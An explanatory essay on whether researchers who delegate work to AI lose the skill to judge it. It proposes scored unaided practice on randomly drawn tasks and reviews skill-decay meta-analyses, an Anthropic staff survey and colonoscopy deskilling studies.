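# Unaided practice on randomly chosen research tasks as a guard against deskilling

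## Why researchers would do sampled tasks without AI

Unaided practice means doing a task without AI help to keep the skill it requires. In the version for researchers, a person regularly picks an upcoming task at random, does it alone, and gives the result to someone who assesses it. The task could be a literature search, a statistical analysis, a proof, a piece of experiment code, or the hunt for a bug behind a strange measurement. The rest of the work goes on as before, with much of it delegated to AI systems. The unaided task will usually take longer, but the researcher hopes to gain judging skill, which is the ability to tell sound research from flawed research, whoever produced it.

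The practice is regular, random, unaided and scored, and each element has a different purpose. Working without AI keeps the researcher from skipping the hard step, which may be the one that most needs exercise. A regular schedule helps keep the retention interval, the time since a person last used a skill, from growing unnoticed. Random selection prevents people from picking tasks they like or already do well. Scoring lets researchers and others see whether the skill is holding up. Together, random selection and scoring give an estimate of how well someone could do their whole job unaided, whereas an average score on favourite tasks estimates very little.

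The practice share is the fraction of a person's tasks, or of their working time, that goes to unaided practice. The two fractions can differ widely. Suppose a researcher has forty tasks in a month that would take equally long with AI, and does one randomly chosen task without it, which takes ten times as long. The practice share is 2.5% of tasks but about 20% of working time.

### What delegation takes away

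How much practice researchers are losing depends on how much they delegate. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on August data, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development put the February share at under 1%. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so its estimate deserves some discount. But humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, so even if the true share were half as large, what they do all day would have changed a lot in six months.

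Supervision of this kind can erode the skills a supervisor needs to take over. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control. The operator of an automated plant has to watch that the system is working and, if it is not, either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual control skills, and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive ones. Bainbridge cites 1974 studies by Edwards and Lees that compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one level to another. The experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with the inexperienced ones it oscillated around the target. Physical skills of this sort deteriorate when people stop using them, especially the fine points, such as how far to move a control and when. A once-skilled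 operator who has since only watched may therefore handle the plant like a beginner when something has already gone wrong.

The same worry lies behind aviation's efforts to preserve manual flying. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The paper argues that as these systems become more capable, their overseers lose skill and grasp of the situation, so people are least ready to step in when it matters most. It adds that overseeing itself does damage, because people who approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve and don't exercise the knowledge they would need to refuse well.

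The comparison of operators tested manual control, whereas a supervising researcher's work is mostly diagnosis. Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice its supervisors depend on still explains how researchers could lose skill, but her evidence on manual control can't be used to estimate how much someone who reads experiment logs would lose, or how fast. In one respect, researchers are worse off than operators. A fault in a plant tends to show on a dial, but a flawed analysis can look exactly like a sound one, so researchers need the skill to judge every result, including those that show no sign of a problem.

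Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that following a plan of many steps as it unfolds is a much heavier mental load. They seem right that overseeing an agent is harder, but that doesn't settle whether people who do it for years get worse or better at it.

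### Deskilling and never-skilling

Bainbridge's operator once knew how to run the plant. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog commentary that shares her paper's title, notes that she assumed people had done every task before a machine took it over, and that many present-day systems never had a manual period. Similarly, some researchers once had a skill and can lose it through disuse (deskilling), while others fail to acquire it because AI did the work from the start (never-skilling).

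*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, by the astronomers Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), gives two examples of how using AI can affect skills. In one, a student has AI write code, finishes the project sooner and learns less about software development. In the other, a senior scientist has AI summarise the literature, takes in information more efficiently and becomes less practised at evaluating it.

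Random draws suit researchers who can already do the task, even if they are out of practice. A first-year student who draws a task from a senior colleague's list will probably fail and may not learn much from it. For junior staff, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes nearly the reverse of a random draw. Its system would track each person's progress and assign tasks at the edge of what they can do. AI agents would supply templates at first and withdraw that help as the person improves.

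Seniority doesn't determine whether someone is maintaining a skill or learning a new one. An experienced engineer who uses AI to work in an unfamiliar field has no existing skill there to maintain, so if a task from that field is drawn, the engineer will be learning to do it for the first time.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Some of the people who work most closely with AI have noticed deskilling in themselves. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. For the rest, they worked alongside Claude and checked its output.

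Some interviewees worried about losing the ability to check Claude's work. Anthropic's researchers describe a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely on work that mattered. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and that only someone with experience would have seen what was wrong with it.

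Several interviewees described how engineers gradually lose practice. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the fix, but learns how the system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the problem, the engineer misses that learning. If this account is right, much of the value of an unaided task comes from reading that doesn't contribute to the solution. Another engineer compared growing trust in Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last mile of a familiar one, and finally for the daily commute. People can stop navigating for themselves this way without ever deciding to.

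Some engineers deliberately do some of their work without Claude. One said that every so often they don't use it, even on a problem it could certainly handle: "It helps me keep myself sharp." This is the simplest form of unaided practice, in which the engineer chooses both the time and the task, and nobody checks whether the practice keeps them sharp.

The interviews also give a reason to distrust that freedom of choice. Staff said they tend to hand over work that is boring, low-stakes or easy to verify, and to keep high-level design and work that requires taste. One said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. People who choose their own practice this way will keep practicing what they enjoy and neglect the dull parts, and there is no reason to expect fewer errors in the dull parts of AI-produced research. Staff are also keeping less of the work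 for themselves. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, the share of sessions spent on code design or planning rose from 1.0% in February 2025 to 9.9% in August.

Other colleagues saw no loss worth preventing. One admitted to atrophying as a software engineer but expected the skills to come back if needed, and did not need them at present. One had lost only lesser skills, such as making charts, and could still write the critical code. Another objected to the word "rusty" because it assumes that programming will someday return to what it was before AI. These answers mix two claims. The first is that lost skills return quickly, which experiments can test. The second is that nobody will need the skills again, which is a claim about the future of the work. It only partly answers the paradox of supervision, because a person might never write code by hand again and still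 have to know whether a program does what its author claims.

All of this evidence is testimony. Unlike the researchers who have studied doctors performing colonoscopies with AI, Anthropic gave no skill tests. It also did not count how many engineers practise without Claude. Of the 132 survey respondents, 68 answered open posts on internal channels and 64 replied to direct messages sent to 207 people. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. People with strong views are probably over-represented. The answers were not anonymous and went to an employer that sells Claude, and Anthropic's researchers expect this made staff more positive about it. That bias would make complaints of atrophy less likely, so I would not discount them much because of it.

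The survey is also old for this field, since the strongest models its respondents had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

### Existing proposals and their missing elements

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would have the system that assigns work, rather than the individual, decide when people practise. In their framework, a delegator, often itself an AI agent, splits a goal into tasks and assigns each to an AI agent or a person based on cost, speed, quality and risk. If the delegator considered nothing else, people would be left with the odd cases that the agents could not handle, and without the routine work that prepares anyone to handle them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that the system should "perhaps occasionally" accept some inefficiency and give people tasks it would otherwise have assigned elsewhere, purely to maintain their skills. They want to avoid a future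 in which a person can delegate but cannot accurately judge the outcome.

The proposal takes up one paragraph of a long paper and does not specify a share of tasks, a frequency, or a number of hours. Percentages that secondary accounts attach to it do not come from the paper. The authors also do not specify that the person must work without AI, so someone who received such a task could pass it to an assistant. The framework does include checks on finished work, but they are meant to determine whether a task is complete and whom to trust with the next one. The authors do not connect them to measuring whether an expert's skill has lasted.

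The proposal also lacks a random draw, which is a little surprising because they expect deskilling to be especially likely where the system has a consistent bias in which tasks go to people and which to machines. A random draw would correct that bias directly, since every kind of task would eventually go to a person. Still, the proposal has an advantage over the engineer's private habit, because a busy person cannot quietly let it lapse.

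Mitchell and colleagues come closer to the full practice. One of the many measures they list for keeping human oversight effective is "domain skill maintenance exercises", in which overseers regularly perform their underlying task without AI. The exercises are meant to preserve the expertise people need to evaluate AI output, and to keep an organisation from ending up with nobody who understands the work. A related measure is rotation, which moves people between different tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. But Mitchell and colleagues don't say how often the exercises should happen or who should pick the task, and they don't propose scoring the results. This is a position paper, and they report no trial of the exercises.

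Mitchell and colleagues propose testing overseers with canaries, which can be known errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A missed canary can trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Canaries measure judging skill directly, whereas scores on sampled tasks measure the ability to do the work. A laboratory that used both could find out whether its people's unaided scores predict how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data for performance reviews, and that people may start aiming for good scores instead of good oversight. Scores on sampled tasks would carry the same risks.

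Policies for individual research groups start instead from the question of which uses of AI to allow. Ntampaka and colleagues sketch four deliberately exaggerated types of laboratory, one of which, the "Craftsmanship" lab, regards scientists rather than papers as its main product. Its members generally try a task independently before they consult AI. The tasks are not scheduled, randomly chosen or scored, and the unaided work ends once members consult AI. The rule also loosens with seniority. Students may have to wait until they are fluent before using AI to generate code, while experienced researchers might rely on it heavily. This protects students against never-skilling but does very little to prevent deskilling among experienced researchers.

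The same authors reprint a policy that the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group adopted in early 2025. Before using AI output, members must be able to answer yes to several questions, including whether they have the expertise to evaluate it critically. The policy makes this expertise a condition of using AI output, but doesn't provide for any practice to maintain it.

| Scheme | Source | Regular | Random | Unaided | Scored |
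|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Claude aside now and then | Anthropic | No, occasional | No, the engineer chooses | Yes | No |
| Extra tasks for people | Tomašev and colleagues | No, occasional | No, the system chooses | Not specified | Not as a test of skill |
| Skill maintenance exercises | Mitchell and colleagues | Yes, no interval given | No | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Mitchell and colleagues | No interval given | No | Part of the time | No |
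| Trying a task before consulting AI | Ntampaka and colleagues | No schedule | No | Until the AI comes in | No |

No row includes a random draw or a score that researchers could use to check whether they have kept the skill. None of these authors has tested the complete practice, so the case for it has to come from evidence about its parts, beginning with how quickly unused skills fade.

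## How fast unused skills decay

To measure decay, researchers train people on a task, score them at the end of training, and score them again after a period without practice, called the retention interval. The drop in score is the loss over that interval. In most studies the interval is days or weeks, because it is hard to bring volunteers back after a year and harder to be sure that they didn't practise in between.

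One study may count typing errors while another times people assembling a machine gun. To put such results on one scale, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) converts each loss to a standardised effect size:

d = (average score at retest − average score after training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose trainees average 80 points after a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 72 points six months later. Then d is −0.8, where the minus sign means a loss. If scores follow a normal curve, a loss of one standard deviation moves an average trainee to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group. d depends on how much people differ from one another, and it is not the fraction of skill lost. The same eight-point drop would give a d of −1.6 if the standard deviation were 5.

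### What the pooled studies found

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, gathered 189 independent data points from 53 articles and dropped 11 outliers. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data. The average losses were as follows.

| Time without practice | Data points | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
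| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large but don't grow steadily with time. People appear to have lost more after two weeks than after two months. That pattern is unlikely for any single skill, and it probably appears because each row contains different tasks and people. Half the data come from gaps of a week or less, and the figure for more than a year is based on three data points.

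That last figure is also easy to misread. The article's abstract and discussion put the loss after a year at 1.4 standard deviations, but its table gives 1.27. A d of −1.4 means that the average person, after a year away, would score below about 92% of the newly trained group. The discussion describes people as performing at "less than 92% of their performance level", which sounds like a loss of 8%.

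Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. Performance declined almost as much on realistic tasks as on artificial ones. These averages combine all lengths of time without practice, so some of the differences may only reflect which tasks researchers happened to retest early.

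Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the training standard. Someone who needs ten trials to complete a task without error, and then does five more, has overlearned by 50%. Earlier reviewers ranked overlearning among the best protections against decay, while Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect. But only 30 of their data points included information on overlearning, and the amounts varied little, so the weak result is poor evidence against it.

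People retested under the original conditions lost 0.94 standard deviations, while those retested in a different place or with a different procedure lost 2.07. This was the largest difference, but only four data points had changed conditions, so its size is very uncertain. If the gap is real, researchers should practise on tasks from their actual work rather than on exercises written for the purpose.

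*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It covers only procedural skills, meaning learned actions that involve movement, such as resuscitation, surgery, typing or golf putting. The analysis, detailed in Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, treats time as continuous and fits a straight line, rather than sorting intervals into bins. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. Speed and measures that mix speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06.

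Tatel also compared these losses with what people had gained from training, a more intuitive measure than d. The table shows the predicted share of the training gain that remains.

| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | None | 12% | 16% |

According to the published figures, half the gain is lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

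The newer work's main revision is to the estimated loss in the first week. Arthur and colleagues had found a loss of one standard deviation within seven days. Tatel applied their method to studies from the same period, but only to procedural skills, and found a loss in accuracy of 0.13 standard deviations within a week. One explanation is that the original pool included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Beyond a year, Tatel found a larger loss than the original had, at 2.51 standard deviations, but from only seven data points.

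The monthly rates are averages over very different tasks, and the retention interval explains little of the variation between studies, about 14% for accuracy and 5% for speed. Time away from a task is therefore a weak guide to how much skill someone has lost. Data on long gaps are also still scarce, with only 14 of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main data exceeding a year.

The true losses may be larger than these averages. In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes that Tatel coded, people did better at the retest than at the end of training, and 122 of those came after gaps of more than a week. These gains are surprising, because people rarely improve at a skill without practising it. Tatel suspects that many retests let people relearn the skill during the test. An average score over ten golf putts, for example, hides a poor first putt. Some people may also have traded speed for accuracy,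 or practised without the experimenters knowing.

One of Tatel's comparisons is close to a test of unaided practice. In some studies, people had occasional chances to perform the task during the interval, such as through an earlier retest, a simulator or a hospital rotation. Their accuracy declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly than in the other studies (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.11). Over a year, that difference would add up to about 0.7 standard deviations, with a range of 0.2 to 1.3. Mixed measures showed a similar benefit that was just short of statistical significance, and speed showed almost none. The comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways, so it can't establish that the practice caused the slower decline. The result is still encouraging, because the practice was infrequent and mostly not designed to preserve skill.

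### Forgetting curves and the spacing of practice

A straight line can't describe forgetting for ever. If it continued far enough, people would end up worse than before their training. Psychologists more often use a power law:

R = a × t^(−r)

Here R is the strength of a memory or skill t days after practice, a is its strength after one day, and r sets how fast it falls. With r = 0.2, R is 63% of its first-day value after 10 days, 40% after 100 days and 25% after 1,000 days. R falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in time, so most of the loss comes early.

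Tatel tried curved fits. For speed and mixed measures, they fitted no better than a straight line. For accuracy they fitted better, but they implied that skill recovered at some intervals without practice, which made no sense, so Tatel kept the line. The line starts at a loss of 0.25 rather than zero, perhaps because skill drops quickly at first, which a straight line cannot show.

How often researchers need to practice depends on the shape of the decay curve. If loss is linear, shortening the gap between sessions from twelve months to six cuts the loss in half. Under the power law above, the same change raises R at the end of the gap only from 31% to 35% of its first-day value, so a researcher would need much shorter gaps to see a real benefit. Neither calculation accounts for the way repeated sessions can slow forgetting.

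Practice sessions preserve a skill best when they are spaced out, which psychologists call the spacing effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) pooled 63 studies and found that people who spaced their practice outperformed people who crammed it by 0.46 standard deviations on average, though the benefit depended on the kind of task. Pavlik and Anderson offer one possible explanation in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*. In their model, each practice trial leaves a memory trace with its own decay rate, and the trace fades faster if the memory was still highly active during the trial. An hour of practice therefore has less lasting benefit when it immediately follows another.

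The Predictive Performance Equation, which researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed, combines the amount of practice, its recency and its spacing. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark report that the laboratory has validated it on tasks from learning word pairs to medical skills training. Walsh, Gluck and colleagues assessed it against ten criteria, five theoretical and five practical, in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*. Its core is two formulas:

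M = N^c × T^(−r)

r = b + m × (average of 1 ÷ ln(lag + e))

M is the strength of the skill, and N is how many times the person has practised it. T is the average age of that practice, weighted toward recent practice. The lags are the gaps between practices, and m sets how much that spacing matters. The baseline decay rate is b, and e is the constant 2.718. Longer lags make the bracket smaller, which lowers the decay rate.

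Two hypothetical researchers each have twelve hours a year for unaided practice on one kind of task. One uses all twelve hours in a single day, and the other practises for an hour every thirty days. The comparison is on day 360, just before either practises again. Each hour counts as one practice, time is in days, and each practice is weighted by its age to the power −0.6, with c = 0.1, b = 0.1 and m = 0.3. These values are illustrative and do not come from data on researchers.

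For the researcher who practised once, T is 360 days, the decay rate is 0.40 and the strength, M, is 0.12. For the one who practised monthly, T is 148 days, the decay rate is 0.19 and M is 0.51. The same twelve hours leave about four times the strength when practised monthly. This doesn't mean four times the score, because the full model converts strength to performance in a further step.

Recency accounts for only a small part of the gap. If the single long session decayed at the monthly researcher's slower rate, M would be 0.43, not far below 0.51. Nearly all the advantage comes from the spacing term, so it depends on the value of m, and the right value for debugging or statistical analysis is unknown. Estimating m from a few people's scores would be difficult. *Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* warns that the parameters of such models can be correlated, which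 makes any one of them hard to interpret. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence report on predicting training requirements, found that a planning model's output depends heavily on how it represents learning and forgetting. The example supports short, regular sessions over a yearly one, but it doesn't show whether monthly practice is often enough. It also assumes that useful practice fits into an hour, and many research tasks will not.

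### What fades and what lasts

Multi-step procedures are the usual example of a skill that decays quickly. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support assessment two years after certifying. Early experiments found that people forget fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight checks, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target or solving a problem.

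The pooled evidence is mixed on whether fixed sequences fade faster than continuous tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that continuous tasks faded more, probably because so many of those in their data were cognitive and scored for accuracy, both of which go with larger losses. Tatel found that fixed sequences faded faster on mixed measures but not on accuracy. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also found more decay for fixed sequences. For a researcher, the nearest equivalents to fixed sequences would be the exact steps for submitting a job to a computing cluster or the options of a rarely used statistics package. Losing these is annoying, but documentation can replace most of them.

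Well-learned knowledge can last far longer. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned in school up to fifty years earlier. Most had hardly used the language since. Their knowledge fell for the first three to six years, stayed level for up to about thirty years, and then declined again. How much they still knew depended on how far they had studied Spanish and on their grades.

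In *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content*, Bahrick and Hall (1991) found that people who went on to study calculus or higher-level mathematics at university kept most of their school algebra for 50 years, even without further practice. People who had done equally well in the school course but took no university mathematics fell to near chance. This may be because later courses made the first group use algebra repeatedly over several years, which is a form of spaced practice, though people who choose calculus also differ in other ways from people who don't.

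An earlier experiment by Bahrick (1979), described by Arthur and colleagues, is another reason for caution about end-of-training scores. People with previous experience of the material retained more than newcomers, even though everyone had reached the same level right after training. Two researchers who score alike on an unaided task today may therefore lose the skill at very different rates if one has done such work for fifteen years and the other for one.

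### Savings in relearning

Even when people do badly at a retest, they usually need less time to recover the skill than they needed to learn it. Psychologists call the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn

Someone who took 50 hours to learn a method and needs 10 to get it back has savings of 80%.

The earliest evidence comes from researchers who experimented on themselves. Tatel recounts that Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Hill learned to type through five months of daily practice, then tested how fast he could relearn after 25 years and again after 50, when he was past eighty. In these studies, people returned below their old level but regained it in less time than they had first taken to reach it. The samples were tiny and the subjects knew what they were looking for,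 but the effect is familiar to anyone who has ridden a bicycle again after ten years.

Savings in relearning give some support to the Anthropic engineer who expected lost skills to return when needed. A researcher who has a week to brush up on Bayesian statistics before writing an analysis will relearn much more in that week because of past training. But the researcher has to notice the need, and someone who can no longer see that a prior is absurd will approve the analysis and never start relearning. Tatel makes a related point about resuscitation, where the quality of the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives, so it matters little that the rescuer would have been fluent by the tenth minute. Most research is less urgent, and a reviewer with time to warm up can work through a similar problem before judging the actual one.

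Savings also affect how to interpret a practice score. The first attempt after a long gap shows what a person could do without warning, and the third attempt shows how quickly the skill returns. A laboratory that records only the higher of the two scores will repeat the mistake that Tatel suspects in many retention studies.

### How much practice keeps an expert expert

Most participants in decay studies had recently learned a task and then stopped doing it. Krampe and Ericsson (1996), in *Maintaining Excellence*, studied people with decades of experience who still played the piano. They compared young and older pianists, both professionals and accomplished amateurs, on general tests of mental speed and on tasks related to playing.

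Age slowed both the older amateurs and the older professionals on the general tests. On the musical tasks, the older amateurs had declined about as much, but the older professionals were only slightly below the young ones. Among the older professionals, those who had done more deliberate practice in later adulthood had kept more of their skill. Deliberate practice means working on tasks chosen in order to improve, at a suitable difficulty and with prompt feedback, and it doesn't include ordinary playing. The older professionals practised about ten hours a week, less than half as much as the young professionals.

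Keeping a skill seems to take much less work than building it, which favours unaided practice. Ten hours a week is still a quarter of a normal working week, and few laboratories would accept that much practice. Researchers may need less, because the pianists were trying to keep fast, precise finger movements as they aged, and it is easier to remain a competent judge of other people's statistics. The study also can't show how little practice is enough. None of the professionals had given up practice, and some may have practised less because their playing had already declined.

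### From typing and surgery to research

These rates are hard to apply to research, partly because almost nobody has measured how quickly research skills, or anything like them, decay. Tatel excluded every task without a physical movement, so the best current estimates cover skills such as intubation and golf but not checking a proof. Arthur and colleagues included cognitive tasks and found that they decayed more than physical ones. But 83 of their 109 cognitive data points came from artificial tasks, and how well people remember a laboratory exercise is a poor guide to how well they retain a skill like experimental design.

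Tatel, however, found that people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, most clearly on mixed measures, and Wang found only modest decay on complex tasks. Both findings suggest that research skills could hold up well. But Wang also found more decay on tasks with greater cognitive demands, and research is both complex and cognitively demanding. It would be wrong to apply the 6.5-month half-life for accuracy to a scientist's ability to read a regression table.

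The participants also had far less training than a working scientist. Many studies stopped training after a single error-free trial or a fixed number of hours. A researcher with a doctorate has used the central ideas of the field in hundreds of settings over many years, and Bahrick's results suggest that such knowledge fades slowly. The meta-analyses probably overstate how much of it is lost. They may be more accurate for a technique that a researcher learned recently, used on two projects and then handed to an AI system.

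Researchers who delegate still read code, question results and choose what to try next, whereas the participants in these studies stopped practicing entirely. Because these researchers use some parts of the skill daily and others not at all, a retention interval measured from the last time they did the whole task alone will exaggerate the disuse of the parts they still use. But reading a finished analysis may exercise less of the skill than it seems to. The studies in these meta-analyses tested whether people could still perform a task, not whether they could still find a mistake in someone else's work.

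## What happens to professionals' unaided skill once AI does the work

Unlike most volunteers in skill-decay studies, professionals who use AI were usually experts before it arrived, and they stay in the job while it takes over part of the work. Finding out whether they are losing skill requires measuring how well they work alone before they get the AI and again after months of using it. Few workplaces keep records that allow this, but colonoscopy clinics do, because doctors write down what they find at every examination and the AI can be off on some days.

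In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so a fall in the rate matters to patients.

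### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed detection software in late 2021. The centres were part of a larger trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to adjust. They compared 795 colonoscopies from about the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

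The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Individual rates fell for most of them and rose for only four, although many did too few examinations for their own figures to be reliable.

A change in the patients could explain the result. Those in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and people under 60 have far fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. The adjustment was crude, though, because it divided patients by age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The clinics also had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations.

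The number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies it recorded. However, patients from further down the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas in the first place.

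When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues read this as AI partly making up for the doctors' decline. The same result would occur if the doctors were as good as ever and the new patients had fewer adenomas. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

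In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect further published criticisms, including the small number of doctors and the lack of data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back). They also note that the study's other outcomes did not get significantly worse, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

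That last objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, nearly the same as the fall of about 21% in the detection rate. The fall in the average missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because adenoma counts vary more from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the confidence interval also includes a fall of nearly half.

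The missing withdrawal times are a bigger gap. A doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma will miss it however long the inspection takes, but one who has merely become less careful will probably hurry, which the times would have shown. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suspect that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

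Another reason to doubt that disuse caused the fall is that the doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, on days they didn't choose. Nearly half their work was therefore unaided, on something close to randomly chosen tasks, and the gaps between unaided procedures can seldom have been long. Nothing in the research on skill decay would lead us to expect a loss of a fifth under those conditions. If the drop is real, either it came from reduced attention or a great deal of unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. But nobody ran the AI-free days as practice, so they are a poor test of scored sessions that people take seriously.

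This complicates the remedy several correspondents recommended. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to schedule "deliberate AI-off practice", in routine work or on a simulator, and to track performance with and without AI separately. They also argue that some of the change may be harmless, because doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may focus on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if a hospital lets unaided ability lapse.

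Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue as van de Sande and colleagues. They describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also defend the implication that, if using AI makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials comparing doctors with and without AI have overstated its benefit, because the unaided performance of doctors in the comparison group had already declined.

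### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial at three Norwegian outpatient clinics. Thirteen doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

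The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, so the direction of change can be compared with the Polish results, but the percentages can't be compared directly.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
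| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate stayed above its starting level, but mainly because the doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase. Almost no gain remained in an analysis that accounted for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The trial therefore provided no clear evidence that these doctors had learned from the software or lost skill to it. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

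The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Individual results were very noisy. One experienced doctor went from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another from 14.3% to 27.7%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

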